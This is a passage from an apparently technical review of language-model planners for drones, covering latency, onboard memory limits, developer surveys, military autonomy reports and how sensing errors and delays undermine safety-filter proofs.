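| Xiao and colleagues | Remote server | 9.4–9.8 seconds | 3 (one result per task) | 0 |
| Cai and colleagues | Laptop, over Wi-Fi | Not given for the flight | 1 | 0 |
| Park and colleagues | Remote service, through a laptop | About 4.3 seconds in simulation | 10 | 0 |

None of these tests had an opponent.

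FM-Planner's slow answers did little harm because the drone also moved slowly. Its goals were less than 6 metres from the start and the flights took 20 to 25 seconds, so it got only 0.2 to 0.3 metres closer to the goal per second. Xiao and colleagues consider a nine-second wait for an answer acceptable because the overall route doesn't need frequent updates. That is reasonable for stationary obstacles, but a classical search algorithm can also plan around those. In their simulations, A\* succeeded as often as the same kind of language model, and its route was equally long past two obstacles and half a metre shorter past three.

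In the LLM-Land flight, the language model classified the manikin as a moving obstacle, and the drone climbed over it and landed. The manikin never moved, so the flight didn't test the situation the system was built for. Cai and colleagues conclude that their models run effectively in real time on the Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots. But the real drone didn't run its language model on an Orin NX, and the response times quoted earlier came from a laptop. Cai and colleagues also list the speed of current embedded hardware as a limitation, calling it "a significant bottleneck".

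The Crazyflie test is the most informative of the three because it compares flights with and without the language model. Using only its local policy, the drone never got within a metre of its goal in ten flights. With one call to the language model per flight, it succeeded in all ten, and Park and colleagues recorded no safety events. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but with only ten successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). All the flights also used the same kind of blocked layout.

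The test also doesn't show whether the drone needed a language model. A hand-written routine, such as backing out of a dead end and trying the other branch, might have worked as well. In simulation, Park and colleagues tried hand-written rules for deciding when to call the model. In the hard scenarios, 39 of 40 runs reached the goal with these rules, compared with 38 with the learned trigger. But both versions used the same language model to decide what to do once it was called.

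The Crazyflie flights succeeded with a short list of permitted actions and a conventional program to carry them out, but they don't show that a language model needs either. None of these tests removed one of them and repeated the flights. FM-Planner's model wrote its own coordinates instead of choosing from a list, so a list isn't strictly necessary for slow flight past stationary obstacles. A restricted list is easier to check in advance, which is a good reason to use one even without proof that reliable flight requires it.

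### Fitting the model on the drone

None of those three drones carried its language model. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) describes a system that runs both the model and its knowledge base on board, using a Jetson Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. A smaller board with 8 gigabytes couldn't hold the vision, knowledge-base, language-model, positioning and control software at the same time. The 16-gigabyte board draws 25 watts and, with its carrier board, weighs about 180 grams, more than four of the 40-gram drones that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew in their pursuit tests.

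The language model in this system has only half a billion parameters. The software also saves the model's answer for each category of object, so the drone waits for the model only when it encounters a new category. This let the perception loop run about ten times a second over 20 runs. But a wrong answer would apply to every later object in that category, much like a bad entry in a knowledge base.

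Response time depends on the length of the answer as well as the size of the model. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a system for teams of robots, a model with 4 billion parameters took 12.4 seconds per answer on a more powerful Jetson board and 4.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The board produced 27 tokens a second, and the average answer was 335 tokens long. At that speed, a 20-token answer would take about 0.7 seconds, plus the time to read the prompt.

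Better software also shortens response times. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports cutting the time per token for a 2-billion-parameter model on an Orin NX from 0.227 to 0.032 seconds. At that speed, a 20-token answer would take 0.6 seconds instead of 4.5. A planner like SAGE-LLM's, which picks an instruction from a fixed set, could answer in a few tokens. But such a short answer leaves no room for the model to write out its reasoning first, which may make its choices worse.

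Another approach is to keep the drone flying while the computer works out its next movements. *VLA-AN* (2025) uses a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The drone carries out one sequence of movements while the network computes the next from newer images. This avoids pauses, but the drone acts on older images and could miss a target's sudden turn. The paper reports that success rates on two real drones were comparable to those in simulation.

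Memory limits the choice of model. Compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 gigabytes, and a 32-billion-parameter model needs 16, which is all the memory on the Orin NX. Of the six language models in SAGE-LLM's comparison, Qwen3-8b is probably the only one that would fit on such a board with the rest of the software, and it caught the fewest targets. A drone that needed a better planner would therefore have to carry a larger computer or send its queries over a radio link.

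Armed forces face the same choice, according to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The most capable models need too much memory to fit on drones and are too slow for many fast-paced tasks. If a drone uses a remote computer instead, an enemy can jam the link. Smaller models on the drone avoid that problem but have narrower abilities. GovAI expects armed forces to use both approaches, and to put the most sophisticated onboard models first on small numbers of large, expensive drones.

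GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on most drones, assuming that current hardware limits and the trend towards more efficient models continue. The estimate doesn't cover whether those models would fly well or answer quickly enough. The best models in data centres will probably have improved by then too, so a remote planner may still be better than an onboard one.

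Ground vehicles face looser limits because they can carry heavier computers and batteries. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) applies the onboard approach to self-driving.

### What developers and armed forces use

*When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) compared 74 research papers with 56 open-source projects and surveyed 52 drone developers. Twenty-one of the developers had started a project that combined a drone with a language model, but only 4 had fully deployed it. Among the 31 who hadn't started one, 17 said existing technology already met their needs, 16 said language models didn't perform well enough, and 14 said the models posed security risks. The most common reason fits the results from Electronic Arts' game, where a hand-written behaviour tree did at least as well as a hybrid against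 software opponents.

Developers are more likely than researchers to put the model on the drone:

| Role of the language model | Research papers | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on a remote or ground computer | 52.7% | 41.1% |
| Runs on the drone and assists the flight controller | 38% | 50% |
| Runs on the drone and controls it directly | 5.4% | 10.7% |

Knowledge bases are rarer in practice than in research. About 20% of the papers used retrieval to support decisions, but only 9% of the projects did. This may be because a knowledge base takes work to build and maintain. Chen and colleagues mention the extra data it needs.

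Only about 7% of the developers contacted for the survey responded, and it may have missed people who work on private commercial or military systems. The figures also rely on developers' own descriptions of their projects, so a drone described as "fully deployed" may not have been independently tested for reliability.

In 71% of the open-source projects, the language model generated control logic or flight commands, sometimes as scripts. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested language models on a related task, writing software that would let a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Once the software is running, the drone doesn't have to wait for a language model to answer, which avoids most of the long delays of the other designs, but the model must anticipate what the drone will encounter.

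Andon Labs split the job into five parts, including building a map, finding the drone's position on it and following the person. Of the 15 models it tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. Over ten simulated runs, it matched the reference software at least once on four of the five parts, but on average it did so on only three. On the real drone, its software followed the person more closely than the reference software did. However, it couldn't navigate between rooms, and it once flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

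Anthropic makes Claude, so it has an interest in the result. Andon Labs ran the evaluations and didn't give Anthropic access to the benchmark, so the test is more independent than a developer's own demonstration, although the two companies planned the project together. Anthropic and Andon Labs acknowledge that the drones flew slowly and that the tests took place in only one office.

There seems to be no public independent test of a military or commercial drone with a language model above its other controllers. According to the CSIS think-tank report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, AI in Ukraine's drones improves particular functions, such as target recognition, tracking and navigation, but doesn't make the whole system autonomous. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* likewise concludes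 that American drones still need significant involvement from pilots.

Russia may have gone further with its V2U drone, which CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in intercepted V2Us, but enough computing power to run perception and decision software. The drones also seemed to choose targets on their own, and civilians have died. None of this is evidence that the V2U uses a language model, because smaller specialised networks can recognise, select and track targets. The V2U therefore suggests that a drone can fight without a pilot, but it doesn't support the case for hybrids.

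### How real flight breaks the assumptions of a proof

A proof for a safety filter assumes accurate sensing, a limit on disturbances such as wind, and commands that take effect on time. Indoor tests make the first two assumptions much easier to satisfy. In FM-Planner's flights, a motion-capture system sent the drone its position 120 times a second. LLM-Land's flight also took place under motion capture. A drone outdoors has to estimate its position from its own sensors.

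Claude Fable 5's crash into the wall shows how sensing errors can make a correct filter fail. Errors in its reconstruction of the office carried over into the drone's position estimate and route. A control barrier function using the same faulty map would have calculated plenty of room in the supposed doorway and let the drone fly on. A separate sensor measuring the distance straight ahead could have prevented the crash if the filter had given its readings priority over the map.

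Other drones do carry such sensors. The quadrotor in *OnFly* (2026), which follows written instructions phrased like speech, has a depth camera and a laser scanner that it uses to work out its position. It completed tasks in a long corridor, across a stepped lawn and up to a second-floor platform. These flights are better evidence about sensing than flights under motion capture, but four tasks are too few to show how often the sensors fail.

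Wind matters more outdoors, and a proof covers gusts only up to the strength the engineers allowed for. Park and colleagues list wind and outdoor perception as future work. The survey *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also names adaptation to changing flight conditions as one of the main open challenges.

Delay affects the fast filter as well as the slow language model. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) notes that the computing time in its benchmark excludes camera exposure, image transmission, flight-controller scheduling, and the response of the motors and airframe. These delays can exceed the computing time. In a simulation for *Aero-VPA* (2026), a decision was usually less than 0.045 seconds old when the software adopted it, but the vehicle then took another 0.24 seconds to begin responding.

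To see the effect on a filter, take the velocity-controlled drone from the earlier examples, hovering 1.5 metres outside its safety margin. The planner orders it to fly straight at the obstacle at full speed. With a response delay of 0.24 seconds, the drone's speed depends on where it was 0.24 seconds ago:

$$\dot h(t) = -\gamma\, h(t - 0.24).$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the drone starts at 1.5 metres per second and slows early enough that it never reaches the margin. If $\gamma$ is 4 per second, the filter allows 6 metres per second at first. By the time the first correction takes effect, the drone has flown 1.44 metres and is 6 centimetres from the half-metre margin. It then crosses the margin and hits the obstacle at about 3 metres per second. Without the delay, the same filter would have kept the drone outside the margin.

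Engineers can correct for a known delay by predicting where the drone will be when a command takes effect and applying the filter to that position. Varying delays are harder to correct. In the simulation for *Aero-VPA*, the program was supposed to send a filtered command every 0.01 seconds, but the decision-making network shared a processing thread with the filter, so slow decisions delayed commands. The longest gap in a typical mission was 0.10 seconds, and the worst gaps were between 0.13 and 0.18 seconds.

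A planner can therefore undermine a safety proof by delaying the filter, even if it never sends a bad command. A language model uses far more computing power than the network in this test, so a drone that carries one should give the filter its own processor or reserved computing time.

Calls to a remote model can also fail. In the simulated runs by Park and colleagues, the remote service failed in 23 of 462 calls, even without jamming. In the hard scenarios, drones that called the model three times per run had nine service failures and succeeded in 25 of 40 runs, while those that called it once had two failures and succeeded in 30. Because the researchers counted any run with a service failure as unsuccessful, the extra failures are enough to explain the gap.

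If the filter runs on the drone, losing the planner should end the mission without making the drone unsafe. In the Crazyflie flights, the software that checked and filtered the language model's answers ran on the laptop, so a failed radio link would have cut the drone off from both the filter and the planner. LLM-Land has a related weakness, because its safety buffer comes from a language model on the ground. If the Wi-Fi fails before the answer arrives, the controller plans its path without the buffer.

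### Real targets

Some language-guided drones have followed moving targets in real flights. *OnFly* tracked a pedestrian who walked in a rough circle, and Claude Fable 5's software followed a person round an office. The small fine-tuned model that Park, Lee and colleagues tested followed its target in some real flights. The published descriptions don't mention any target that tried to escape.

The real flights against learned evaders, such as those by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, all used purely learned policies. SAGE-LLM has been tested only in simulation, and no other hybrid appears to have faced an adaptive opponent on real hardware.

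Researchers could run such a test with equipment they already have. The control software for those small drones ran on a computer on the ground, so adding a language-model planner wouldn't make the drones heavier. The researchers would have to add a few obstacles and, as in the simulated comparison proposed earlier, use the same safety filter for both pursuers and train the evader against each.
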